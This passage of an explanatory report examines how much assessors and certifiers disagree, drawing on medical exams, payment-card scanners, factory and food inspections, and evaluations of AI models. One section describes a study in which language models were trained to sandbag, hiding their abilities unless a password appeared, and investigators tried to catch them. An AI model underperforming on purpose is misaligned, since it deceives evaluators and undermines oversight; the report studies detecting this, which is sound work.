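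Dependability has no agreed minimum, but Ankomah and colleagues cite a recommendation of at least 0.9 for summative evaluations, the kind that produce a final result. The invented scheme would need nine assessors per system to reach that. Brundage and colleagues' lower estimate for a limited audit of an advanced AI system is $300,000, so nine assessors at that price would cost $2.7 million. Making the assessors more alike would usually be cheaper. If clearer requirements reduced the remaining error from 75 to 25, the dependability of one assessor would rise to 0.67.

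Researchers also use a coefficient that ignores differences in strictness between assessors and so gives a higher figure. In the invented scheme it would be 0.57 for one assessor and 0.80 for three. This version suits a competition in which the same judges score everyone, because a strict judge lowers all the scores equally. A certificate depends on a fixed pass mark, so a strict assessor can fail a system that another would pass. For this reason, *Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency*, a study of trainee ear, nose and throat doctors, emphasises the version that includes strictness. A buyer who hears that a scheme has "a reliability of 0.80" should ask which version was used.

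Both versions also depend on which systems apply. If the scheme owner screened out weak applicants in advance and the variance between systems fell from 100 to 25, one assessor's dependability would fall to 0.20, although the assessors were exactly as accurate as before. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports a real case from AI model evaluation. The raters did not disagree much on one safety measure, but its coefficient was only 0.60 because nearly all the models scored close to the maximum and so differed little.

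The standard deviation of the error avoids this problem because it is measured in points and does not depend on how much the applicants differ. *The standard error of measurement is a more appropriate measure of quality*, an analysis of British medical exams, recommends it especially where an earlier exam has narrowed the range of candidates. In the invented scheme, the standard deviation of one assessor's error is 10 points both before and after the screening.

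Suppose also that variation between occasions accounts for 25 of the 75 points of remaining error variance. The standard deviation is then 5 when an assessor repeats their own work and 10 when another assessor takes over. ISO defines limits that the difference between two results should stay within 95% of the time. If errors are normally distributed, these limits are about 2.8 standard deviations. Two scores from the same assessor could easily differ by up to 14 points, and scores from two assessors by up to 28. In this scheme, the seven-point difference between the hospital's two chatbots would mean very little.

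### Telling a strict assessor from one with weak applicants

An assessor that fails half of its clients may be strict or may attract bad products, and comparing pass rates cannot show which. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (McManus, Thompson and Mollon, 2006) separates examiners' strictness from candidates' ability in an exam for British physicians, using marks that 1,259 examiners gave to 10,145 candidates.

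At each station of the exam, two examiners watched the same conversation between a candidate and a patient and marked the candidate independently, so any difference in their marks came from the examiners. Examiners who had never worked together could also be compared. If A had marked alongside B, and B alongside C, the researchers could work out how strict A was relative to C. This only works for examiners linked by a chain of such pairs, so two groups that never mix can't be compared.

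Their model treats the chance of a given mark as depending on four things: the candidate's ability, the difficulty of the station, how high the mark is and how strict the examiner is. With *P* as the probability, the equation is:

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = ability − station difficulty − difficulty of the mark − examiner strictness

Leaving aside remaining error, differences in strictness accounted for about 12% of the variance and differences between candidates for 87%. The comparable share for strictness in the invented scheme is 20%. Correcting the marks for strictness would have changed the result from fail to pass for 2.6% of all candidates and from pass to fail for another 1.5%.

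These effects are small partly because each candidate received 14 marks from ten examiners, so strict and lenient examiners tended to cancel out. When only one firm examines a product, nothing offsets that firm's strictness or leniency. Strictness can also matter much more than it did here. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* cites an exam of communication skills in which examiners' strictness accounted for 44% of the variation in scores and students' ability for only 10.3%.

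A scheme that sends each AI product to only one firm never creates the chain this method needs. The scheme owner could create it by paying a second firm to score a few products each year and varying which firms are paired. Without this overlap, the owner cannot correct for differences in firms' strictness, no matter how many reports it collects.

### What happens at the pass mark

Suppose the invented scheme has a pass mark of 70 and a system deserves 66, which is also the average score assessors would give it. Individual scores are normally distributed around that average with a standard deviation of 10. The system passes if an assessor scores it at least four points too high, which happens 34% of the time. Averaging three assessors' scores reduces the standard deviation to 5.8 and the chance of passing to 24%.

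If the supplier instead hires three assessors separately and uses the best result, the system passes unless all three fail it. Each has a probability of about 0.66 of failing it, so all three do so about 28% of the time. This gives the supplier about a 72% chance of getting a certificate for a product that should fail. The table compares these rules with two stricter ones and shows how each would affect a system that deserves a score of 74.

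| Rule for passing | System that deserves 66 | System that deserves 74 |
|---|---|---|
| One assessor gives at least 70 | 34% | 66% |
| The mean of three is at least 70 | 24% | 76% |
| At least one of three gives 70 or more | 72% | 96% |
| All three give at least 70 | 4% | 28% |
| One assessor gives at least 75 | 18% | 46% |

The errors are most common near the pass mark. A system that deserves 50 would pass one assessor only about 2% of the time.

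The last row of the table uses a guard band, a margin between the requirement and the score needed to pass. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), includes guard bands among its decision rules. The margin nearly halves the chance that the bad system passes, but the good system now fails more often than not. The summary of ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012) describes this as balancing the consumer's risk of accepting a bad item against the producer's risk of having a good one rejected. A wide guard band may be worth the extra failures for a chatbot that gives medical advice, but a supplier of office software could reasonably object to it.

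Repeated attempts are harder to judge because a supplier may have improved the product in between. *Resitting a high-stakes postgraduate medical examination on multiple occasions* likewise distinguishes exam candidates who have improved from those who pass by luck, which it compares to throwing a die until a six comes up. If a supplier fixes its chatbot and the score it deserves rises from 66 to 75, the later pass is legitimate. The scheme owner can tell improvement from luck only if it knows about every attempt and what changed after each one.

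A supplier that tries again is more likely to pass if it changes assessors, even if it chooses each new one at random. The same assessor's strictness and personal priorities stay the same on a second visit, so only the variation between occasions gives the supplier another chance. With the figures above, the system that deserves 66 would have about a 50% chance of passing at least once in three attempts with one assessor, compared with 72% with three different assessors.

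### An error that all assessors share

Averaging works because one assessor's mistakes partly cancel another's. If every assessor makes the same mistake, there is nothing to cancel.

Suppose all the assessors use the same published set of questions, and a supplier has tuned its chatbot to answer them well. The chatbot deserves a failing score of 66, but assessors now give it 72 on average. Adding assessors then makes it more likely to pass wrongly. One assessor would pass it 58% of the time, the mean of three would pass it 64% of the time, and the mean of nine 73%.

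ISO defines the bias of a measurement method as the difference between the average result of all laboratories using the method and an accepted reference value. A single laboratory can also have a bias of its own. Comparing laboratories would reveal that bias but not the bias of the method, because every laboratory shares it.

Dependability cannot reveal a shared error either. In generalizability theory, a "true score" is the average over endless repetitions of the same kind of measurement. In *Novel Use of Generalizability Theory to Optimize Countermovement Jump Data Collection*, a study of female athletes, this meant endless jumps on the same measuring system. If that system always read 5% too high, each athlete's "true score" would also be 5% too high. A dependability of 0.99 would show that a few jumps were enough to estimate this average, even though the average was wrong.

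### Agreement on pass or fail

Many assessors report only whether a system passed. Suppose two assessors, A and B, examine the same 100 systems with these results:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 80 | 8 |
| A fails | 7 | 5 |

Assessors A and B agree on 85 systems, but they would often agree even if their decisions were unrelated, because both pass most systems. A passes 88% and B passes 87%, so by chance they would both pass 76.6% of systems (0.88 × 0.87) and both fail 1.6% (0.12 × 0.13). Adding these before rounding gives a chance agreement of 78.1%.

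Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, measures how far the assessors exceed that level:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.85 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781), or about 0.31. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Landis and Koch, whose labels are widely used, call values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", although they acknowledged that their boundaries were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*.

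The 85% agreement in the table should not reassure a buyer much, because the two assessors agree mainly on the easy cases. Assessor A failed 12 systems, and assessor B passed seven of them, so a supplier whose product A had failed would have had a better than even chance of a pass from B.

### The dispute over kappa when almost everything passes

If A and B had each passed half of the systems and still agreed on 85, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.70. The same rate of agreement can give a kappa of 0.70 or 0.31, depending on how many systems pass. Statisticians disagree about whether this is a fault in kappa.

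Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, argue that kappa can be misleadingly low when evaluators agree on most cases. They asked three evaluators to classify 57 clinical trials, including by whether each trial had randomly assigned individuals or whole communities to treatments. The evaluators agreed on 84.2% of the trials, but kappa was only 0.042. Zec and colleagues recommend Gwet's AC1 instead, which came to 0.881. They find that the problem begins when more than about 60% of cases fall into one category, as they would in most certification schemes.

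AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. Gwet assumes that raters guess on some cases, by tossing a fair coin, and are certain about the rest. This is reasonable, since an assessor may pass 90% of systems because 90% deserve it. Under this assumption, chance agreement cannot exceed 50%. For A and B, who pass 87.5% on average, it is estimated at 2 × 0.875 × 0.125, or 21.9%. AC1 is therefore 0.81, compared with a kappa of 0.31.

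Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that Gwet's estimate of chance agreement is the rate at which two independent raters would disagree. If two assessors each passed 90% of systems at random, independently of each other, they would agree 82% of the time. Kappa would be 0, but AC1 would be 0.78. If they instead disagreed as often as their pass rates allowed, kappa would be −0.11 and AC1 would still be 0.76. Vach and Gerke use the phrase "whitewashing the deficits of binary assessment rules" for the pressure on researchers to switch to AC1 and keep the old labels.

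The clinical trials support them more than Zec and colleagues acknowledge. The published counts show that the three evaluators used the "community" label ten times in all, and the agreement rate implies that only one of the nine trials given this label received it from two evaluators. The near-zero kappa was therefore a useful warning that the evaluators had almost no agreement on which trials belonged to the rare category. In a certification scheme, the rare category is the systems that fail, which a relying party most needs assessors to recognise.

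Kappa is still unreliable when failures are rare, because a few cases largely determine it. The 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.042 ran from −1 to 1, which covers every possible value. A scheme owner should therefore publish all four numbers in the table of verdicts and measure agreement on a sample that includes many doubtful systems. Buyers could then check how often a second assessor confirmed a failure, whichever coefficient they preferred.

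### False passes on a list

A false pass is a certificate given to a system that does not meet the requirements. Suppose 1,000 systems apply to a scheme, 200 are unfit, and assessors pass 95% of the fit ones, which puts 760 fit systems on the list. If assessors also pass 5% of the unfit systems, 10 of the 770 certificates (1.3%) are false passes. If they pass 40%, 80 of the 840 certificates (9.5%) are false passes.

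The proportion of false certificates is seven times as high on the second list as on the first, but the second list is only 9% longer, so hardly anyone would notice a problem from its length. Good suppliers would have no reason to complain either, because the assessors in both schemes treat them equally well.

Letting suppliers try again with another assessor makes both lists less reliable. If every supplier could try up to three assessors whose errors were independent, the share of certificates that are false would rise from 1.3% to 3.4% in the strict scheme and from 9.5% to 16.4% in the lenient one. Good systems gain little because nearly all pass the first time.

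The share of certificates that are false also depends on the share of applicants who are unfit. If half of the 1,000 applicants were unfit, 5% of the strict scheme's certificates would be false, compared with almost 30% of the lenient scheme's. An assessor's record in one market may therefore be a poor guide to how reliable its certificates are in another.

A scheme owner might hope to detect lenient assessors by measuring how often assessors agree. The next table again uses 200 unfit systems out of 1,000 and gives the results for two assessors who examine all of them. In every scheme, each assessor passes 95% of the fit systems, and their errors on those systems are independent. The schemes differ only in how the assessors treat unfit systems.

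| Treatment of unfit systems | Agreement | Kappa | False certificates from one assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each passes 5%, independently | 90.5% | 0.73 | 1.3% |
| Each passes 40%, independently | 82.8% | 0.36 | 9.5% |
| Both pass the same 40% | 92.4% | 0.72 | 9.5% |

Kappa reveals leniency when the assessors' errors are independent, but not when both assessors pass the same unfit systems. A lenient pair with these shared errors has the highest agreement of the three pairs and almost the same kappa as the strict pair. Such a pair would resemble the ten payment card assessors who all read the shop's policy and never searched its logs.

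Requiring both assessors to pass a system would not solve this either. If the lenient assessors err independently, the proportion of certificates that are false would fall from 9.5% to 4.2%. If they share a blind spot, it would rise slightly to 10%, because the same 80 bad products would still pass while a few more good ones failed.

Agreement alone therefore cannot show that an assessment is valid. The scheme owner could tell the strict assessors from those with a shared blind spot only by giving both pairs some systems whose faults it already knew.

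## How far assessors differ in established schemes

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, ran a test of this kind on part of the payment card scheme. They built an online shop with known faults and asked scanning services to certify it. Researchers who study human auditors rarely have a factory or restaurant with known faults, but they can use the records of thousands of real visits.

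### A shop with 35 planted flaws

The shop ran on OpenCart, software that real merchants use, and had customer accounts, a basket and a checkout connected to a dummy payment service. Rahaman and colleagues planted 35 flaws in it, 29 of which a scanner could detect from outside. The other six mostly concerned stored data, such as card security codes kept in the database, which no outside scan can detect. Under the council's rules, a merchant must fix 26 of the 29 before a scanner may certify the site.

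The researchers tested six services, four approved by the council and two that sold payment card scans without its approval. Each service first scanned the shop with all the flaws in place. The researchers then fixed only what that service demanded and ordered another scan, repeating this until the service certified the shop. The flaws that remained show how much a certificate from that service can leave unfixed.

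| Service | Approved by the council | Price per year | Flaws detected (of 29) | Flaws left at certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | $2,190 | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 1 | Yes | $2,995 | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 4 | Yes | $495 | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | $250 | 16 | 15 |
| Scanner 6 | No | $236 | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | $804 | 7 | 25 |

Scanner 3 charged monthly and Scanner 6 quarterly, so their yearly prices are calculated from those rates. Rahaman and colleagues appear to have left a firewall flaw out of most of the counts in the last column, so some may be one too low.

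Scanner 4 used Scanner 1's scanning system and gave the same results for a sixth of the price, so a merchant who bought one to check the other would not have got an independent check. The most expensive scanner left more than twice as many flaws in place as the best one, which was also expensive.

The researchers could not name the services because some vendors' terms forbid customers to publish benchmark results. A bank that receives a passing scan therefore can't tell from the experiment whether it came from the service that left seven flaws or the one that left 25.

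### Flaws that scanners missed and flaws they let through

Scanners 1 and 4 shared a system, so the experiment compared five systems. The published results for each flaw show that these systems agreed on only 14 of the 29 flaws, with all five detecting seven and all five missing another seven.

All six scans missed the same seven flaws, including a login page that sent passwords unencrypted and two forms open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form. Each of the seven scored at least 5.3 on a ten-point severity scale, and merchants must fix anything that scores 4 or more.

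The scanners did look for such weaknesses, each sending the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests, many designed to probe its pages and forms. The researchers also tried four general website scanners on the seven flaws. Two commercial products found none, and two open-source programs found one each. This suggests that the available tools were poor at detecting these flaws even when a vendor made an effort. A high rate of agreement can hide shared errors of this kind.

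Other flaws remained because a scanner detected them but did not require a fix. All six services detected that the shop's database accepted connections from the internet, which the council's guidelines treat as an automatic failure. Only Scanners 2 and 5 required the shop to fix it. The other four recorded the problem as minor and certified the shop. Scanner 5 detected one flaw fewer than Scanners 1 and 4, but it left three fewer in place because it required more repairs.

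This difference also explains a contradiction in the paper. None of the six scanners fully complied with the guidelines according to the abstract, but five of the six did not comply according to the body. Those five ignored flaws they had found, while Scanner 2 demanded a fix for everything it reported as a flaw. Scanner 2 still certified a shop with seven flaws that the merchant should have had to fix, so it did not fully comply either. The abstract's count is more useful to a relying party, since an attacker can exploit a flaw whether the scanner overlooked it or ignored it.

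Scanner 2 also wrongly flagged the shop's currency menu as an SQL injection flaw, and the researchers had to change working code to get their certificate. A real merchant would have had to pay a programmer to do the same, and might have switched to a more lenient scanner instead.

### What the council's approval added

The four approved services detected between 16 and 21 flaws. Of the two unapproved services, Scanner 6 detected 16, as many as the approved Scanner 5 at almost the same price. Scanner 3 detected seven flaws but none of the seven planted problems with encryption and security certificates. Rahaman and colleagues say that six services are too few to conclude that unapproved scanners are worse.

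To gain approval, a scanner must pass the council's test on a prepared site. The council told the researchers in May 2019 that this test excludes flaws with a severity score below 4, and that it keeps changing the test so that vendors cannot learn the answers. All seven flaws that every scanner missed scored above 4, so the cut-off does not explain how three approved scanning systems could miss them. The test may have left these flaws out for another reason, or scanners may have been able to pass without finding every flaw. Either way, approval guaranteed at most that a scanner had met a minimum standard, which was low enough to admit scanners that left 15 or 18 flaws in place.

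The council shared the paper with the companies that run its test sites. It agreed that some flaws are hard to check from outside, because a scanner must not disrupt a working shop. It also said it warns or removes scanners after their customers complain.

The experiment has limits. The researchers chose the services by hand, looking for reputable vendors at a range of prices, and dropped two approved ones that never quoted a price. They tested only four of the 97 vendors approved at the time, so the results do not show how good the average vendor was. They also used a 2018 version of the standard, which the council has since revised.

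The experiment also did not cover the people who assess merchants on site, because Rahaman and colleagues could not test them without cooperation from the assessors' firms. They judged that a scanner could check only 31 of the 340 questions in the longest self-assessment questionnaire for merchants, which leaves the rest for a person to judge.

### A survey of 1,203 live shops

Rahaman and colleagues also checked whether real shops had similar flaws. They wrote their own scanner, which ran 17 of the 29 tests, leaving out any that might disrupt a working site, and used it on 1,203 websites that took card payments. Of these, 86% had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification, and 43% had two or more.

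The 86% depends heavily on one requirement. 760 of the sites loaded program code from another site without checking whether anyone had tampered with it. Of the services in the experiment, only Scanner 2 detected this flaw. The published counts imply that between 43% and 66% of the sites would have failed without this requirement. More obvious dangers were rarer. About 14% of the sites failed to redirect visitors to an encrypted connection, and 5% exposed their database to the internet.

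The researchers did not see these shops' certificates but assumed that most had passed a scan, because banks require one. A shop could have changed since its last quarterly scan, or its bank might not have read the report. The survey shows that many shops took card payments despite flaws that should have disqualified them, but it can't show how many of those flaws a scanner had missed or ignored.

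### Auditors who inspect factories

Large companies often hire auditors to check safety and working conditions at their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) describes a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012 under SA8000, a standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows that the standard forbids.

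Short and colleagues studied what affects auditors' reports, using 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried out all the audits between 2004 and 2009. Its auditors answered yes-or-no questions on subjects such as blocked exits, child labour and working hours, and reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit. The researchers left out subjects that auditors interpreted differently from country to country, so their results cover the more clear-cut part of the checklist.

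The researchers' main difficulty was separating differences between auditors from differences between factories. If the company sent its best-trained auditors to the most dangerous factories, those auditors would report more violations even if training had no effect. The researchers therefore compared each factory only with itself at other times, and adjusted for the year, the number of auditors and the number of earlier audits. The last adjustment matters because factories tend to fix problems that auditors point out. Auditors found almost one fewer violation in a factory's second audit than in its first. Without the adjustment, a returning auditor could have appeared lenient just because the factory had improved.

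The comparison would still mislead if the company chose auditors based on what it expected them to find. Its managers said that it chose them by language and availability, and made sure each team had a qualified leader. The researchers also repeated the analysis using the average training and experience at the local office instead of the particular team's, and got statistically indistinguishable results. This evidence is weaker than random assignment would provide, but it makes the obvious alternative explanations less likely.

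| Difference in the audit team | Change in violations reported |
|---|---|
| A member had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The best-trained member had taken one more course | 2% more |
| All women instead of all men | 5% to 6% more |
| Women and men instead of all men | 7% more |
| A member had a graduate degree | No clear change |

Teams with longer service also reported more violations, though the increase levelled off after the first few years. Judging by the published coefficients, a team whose longest-serving member had worked for the company for five years reported roughly a quarter more violations than a team of complete newcomers. Short and colleagues had predicted the levelling off, partly because experienced inspectors feel more confident about leaving minor violations out of a report.

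The data do not show why female auditors reported more violations. One possible reason from the researchers' interviews is that many factories have mostly female workers, who talk more openly to other women. If so, two auditors could ask the same question from the same checklist and get different answers.

Most of these effects are small. For example, a returning auditor reduced the average number of reported violations from 6.5 to 6.2. But if the effects combine as the researchers' model assumes, a mixed-gender team that was new to the factory and whose best-trained member had taken seven more courses would report about 28% more violations than an all-male team with a returning member. Auditors also reported fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit, which suggests a financial influence in addition to the personal ones.

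Auditing firms have a commercial reason to send the same auditors back to a factory. Several managers told the researchers that an auditor who already knows the factory can work faster, which makes the audit cheaper. A client who sees only the price would probably welcome this, without knowing that a returning auditor tends to report less.

These percentages do not show that human auditors differ less than scanners do. The scanner experiment compared individual services, and the best detected three times as many flaws as the worst. Short and colleagues estimated the average effect of particular characteristics, such as training, so two auditors with the same training, experience and gender could still differ greatly without the estimates showing it. The researchers also had no list of each factory's true violations, so they could not tell directly whether the auditors who reported more were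 also more accurate.

### Food inspectors at the end of the day

An inspector's results can also vary with the day's schedule. In the working paper *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2017) studied 12,017 food safety inspections of 3,399 restaurants and other establishments. The 86 inspectors worked in Alaska, Lake County in Illinois and Camden County in New Jersey.

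Ibanez and Toffel compared visits by the same inspector to the same establishment. The differences they found therefore could not come from a strict inspector or a permanently dirty kitchen, and were almost entirely occasion noise, which is variation in one person's judgment from one occasion to the next.

Restaurant inspectors cited 3.15% fewer violations with each further inspection in a day. They cited another 5.07% fewer when an inspection was likely to keep them past their usual finishing time. At these rates, an inspector would cite about 9% fewer violations in the fourth inspection of the day than in the first, and about 14% fewer if the fourth was also likely to run late.

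Inspectors also cited 1.51% more violations at an establishment for each additional violation they had found at the previous one. An inspector who had just found ten violations instead of two would be expected to cite about 13% more at the next restaurant for the same conditions. Ibanez and Toffel suggest that a bad inspection changes inspectors' mood and their expectations of how well businesses in general comply.

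Inspectors do not appear to have produced the first pattern by leaving the cleanest places until last. In the records, establishments with more violations at their previous inspection came very slightly later in the day. Those whose inspections were at risk of running late had averaged 3.1 violations at their previous inspection, compared with 2.3 for the rest. Ibanez and Toffel also adjusted for the time of day, in case kitchens become cleaner towards evening, although inspectors told them that conditions often get worse as more customers arrive.

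Whether the tired inspectors were wrong depends on whether Ibanez and Toffel are right to assume that inspectors sometimes miss violations but do not cite ones that aren't there. Inspectors they interviewed confirmed this, but inspectors are not a neutral source on the subject. If the assumption is true, every drop in citations means more missed violations.

The published version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020), measures fatigue by how long an inspector has already spent inspecting that day and reports the same general pattern. It estimates that inspectors would detect 11% more violations if the daily schedule stopped affecting them and the influence of previous visits doubled. The second condition would be hard for a scheme to arrange, because inspectors would have to see bad results more often. But a scheme owner could limit the number of assessments per day, or avoid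 late-afternoon starts, without changing any requirements.

### Why detailed rules did not remove the differences

The scanners, factory auditors and food inspectors all worked from detailed written requirements. An auditor whose checklist includes blocked exits may still be too tired to walk to the far end of the building, or may accept a familiar manager's assurance that the boxes in front of the door are only there today. Even a rule that leaves no room for judgement may not be applied. Most of the scanning services passed a shop that should have failed automatically because its database was exposed.

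The factory auditors all worked for the same firm, so stricter admission of firms would not have removed the differences among them. The food inspectors' results varied even when the same inspector returned to the same kitchen. A scheme that checks its assessors only when they join will miss both kinds of variation.

The scheme owner can catch some of these failures by reading reports. When a scanner finds an exposed database and certifies the shop anyway, its report contains the evidence, and a simple program could reject every certificate whose report lists an automatic failure. But for each scanner in the experiment, most of the flaws left at certification had never been detected. Undetected flaws made up 11 of the 18 left by Scanners 1 and 4, and all seven left by Scanner 2.

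To find flaws like these, the scheme owner needs either a prepared case or re-performance, in which a second assessor repeats the work. The second assessor should use different methods, because the other scanners would all have missed the same seven flaws that Scanner 2 missed.

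## How far assessors of AI systems differ

Payment scanners and food inspectors check known requirements, but assessors of AI systems often have to design the test as well, which gives them more ways to disagree. One assessor may be able to examine a model's inner workings while another can only send it questions. Assessors may also use different techniques, run the same test with different software, or disagree about whether the same answer is safe.

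Researchers have started to study such differences, though mainly among government testers and academics, not commercial auditors.

### More access to the same five models

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a small team of investigators five language models and asked which were sandbagging, that is, hiding their abilities during a test. An opposing team had trained two of the models to do badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The opposing team had also given models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make the honest ones look suspicious.

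In the first phase, the investigators could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the activity inside the models, but they could not train them. After up to 160 person-hours, they had classified only one of the five models correctly, which is worse than chance. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly judged all three honest models to be sandbagging. In the second phase, they could also train the models and had up to 80 more hours. They caught the sandbagger they had missed, because its scores rose sharply after they trained it on a single correct answer, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly.

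The investigators did not learn their first results before the second phase began, so feedback cannot explain the improvement, although the extra time might. One team and five models are too few to estimate how much access helps in general. But the experiment shows how two firms with different access to the same model could honestly reach opposite conclusions about it.

The choice of technique could have the same effect. In the first phase, the investigators used probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger but also raised false alarms. Reading transcripts and changing prompts mostly made honest models look like sandbaggers. Two firms might well have accused different models if one relied on probes and the other on transcripts.

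Taylor and colleagues took the idea from an earlier game by Marks and colleagues (2025), in which separate teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. The later game added honest models because an auditor can catch every dishonest model by accusing all of them.

Access can also depend on what an assessor thinks to ask for. In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) tried to use a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer to certify an open-source program that recognises emotions in faces. Nobody maintained the program any more, so they had to work mainly from its documentation, but they also wrote to its former developers, who answered their questions. A second assessor with the same code who didn't think to contact the developers would have less evidence wherever the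 documentation was incomplete.

Brundage and colleagues propose that audits state one of four assurance levels, which depend largely on how much access the auditor has. At the first level, which Brundage and colleagues consider the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, auditors see more non-public information and take fewer of the company's statements on trust. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, which is not yet feasible. If one auditor passed a company at the first level and another failed it at the second, a buyer who saw the stated levels could start by checking whether they explained the different results.

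### Two scores for one model

Two assessors with the same access can also get different scores if they use different harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model the test problems, carries out the actions the model chooses and reports what happened.

Suppose a model scores 60% on a reasoning test with a harness that treats every company's models alike, and 90% with a harness that uses the model developer's own features for managing information during a long task.

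Both scores would be correct. A buyer comparing models from several companies should use the lower one, provided the other models were tested with the same harness. A buyer who plans to run the model with its developer's features might reasonably care more about the higher one. But if a scheme set a pass mark of 80% and did not specify the harness, the assessor's choice of harness would decide whether the model passed, and the supplier could ask for the one that gives the higher score. In a test for a dangerous ability, the supplier would prefer the harness that gives the lower score, because it would make the model look safer.

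### Three exercises by government institutes

An international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test AI models, has published three joint testing exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined who did what in each exercise and found no later exercises. The first exercise was a pilot, which NIST described as a starting point for members to discuss their approaches to testing. TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* reported that even in the pilot, small differences in method could affect the results.

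| Exercise | What the institutes tested | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 (pilot) | Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, performance in several languages and invented information | The lead institutes, from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore |
| February 2025 (languages) | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 for unsafe answers in ten languages | Singapore; Australia and Japan also ran one language each |
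| July 2025 (fraud and leaks) | Two AI agents in nine languages | Singapore; France and Korea also ran variations |
| July 2025 (hacking) | Two other models acting as agents | The United Kingdom, the EU AI Office and Australia |

In both language exercises, Singapore ran the main tests, wrote the marking guides and supplied the calculators for the metrics. The other institutes mostly translated the questions and marked the answers. The exercises therefore show more about how people mark answers than about how institutes run tests. If all the institutes had tested the same model separately, the spread of their results would have shown how much testers differ.

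The February exercise came closest to a comparison between testers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Australia repeated the Mandarin test and Japan repeated the Japanese test, with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. The institutes also ran the English test three times and the Japanese test twice, and judged the results consistent enough to use only one run of each test. In ISO's terms, repeated runs by the same tester show repeatability, while the tests by Australia and Japan are a step towards measuring reproducibility.

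Comparing results across languages doesn't show how much testers differ either. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the July exercise on fraud and leaks, the larger agent passed about 33% of the tasks in its worst language and 57% in its best. Different people marked most of the languages, so a low figure could mean that the agent was less safe in that language, that the markers were stricter, or that the translation was poor. Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's marks for the English answers, which gave them some answers in common. To separate the markers' strictness from the agent's safety, as McManus and colleagues did with medical examiners, the institutes would need more answers in common, with each marker scoring independently.

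### Which settings mattered in the hacking tests

The institutes varied the set-up more systematically in the July hacking tests. They used two open-source models, called Model E and Model F in the report, and two collections of tasks, Intercode and Cybench. In each task an agent has to find a hidden piece of text, for example by breaking the encryption on a file. The institutes first agreed on a common set-up, with ten attempts per task and the same tools and computing budget, and then changed one setting at a time.

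Most of the changes made surprisingly little difference. When the institutes removed one of the agents' main tools, the agents usually found a substitute, such as running its commands from inside another tool. Their success rates fell only slightly, although the agents used far more computation. Doubling the limit on how much text Model E could process barely helped, even though the model had regularly reached the old limit.

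The choice of tasks mattered most. In one set of runs, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode but only 10.5% on Cybench. An assessor who reported only a "hacking score" could make the same model look fairly capable or nearly harmless, depending on the benchmark.

Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, affected the two models differently. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average score on Intercode by about 39%. Model F was less sensitive, perhaps because its other settings already limited how much its output could vary. A rule that fixed only the temperature might therefore not ensure a fair comparison between two models.

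Chance also affected the results. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some of its ten attempts but not on others, and Model E did the same on 39. Two assessors who each gave the model one attempt could easily get opposite results on such a task, even if their overall scores were close.

How an assessor counts successes also affects the result. If an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, an assessor who averages the attempts would give it 30% on average. An assessor who counts the task as solved after one success in ten attempts would give full credit about 97% of the time. Seah and colleagues suggest that future exercises could use the second kind of measure. It suits the question of whether an attacker could eventually succeed, but it would greatly overstate the agent's reliability.

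### Failures caused by the test itself

Seah and colleagues also found failures that had little to do with the agents' abilities. The instructions for one Intercode task named a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four failures in ten attempts. In another task, an agent could not download a file that people could open in a web browser. Both agents failed that task on all ten attempts.

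A search for typical error messages found signs of technical problems in 40% of Model F's failed cases and 13% of Model E's. The agents could still have solved these tasks in other ways, so the problems do not explain every failure. But an assessor with a working internet connection might have recorded more successes for the same agent. Because the signs were more common in Model F's failures, the faulty environment may also have held back Model F more than Model E.

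### When markers read the same answer

In both language exercises, the institutes had both people and a language model mark the answers. Assessors may want to use such a "judge" because people cannot read every answer in a large test. The model's verdicts differed from the human ones on 18.9% of the Japanese answers in the February exercise, 15% of the Telugu answers and 10.6% of the Mandarin answers. The disagreement rate was above 5% in six of the ten languages.

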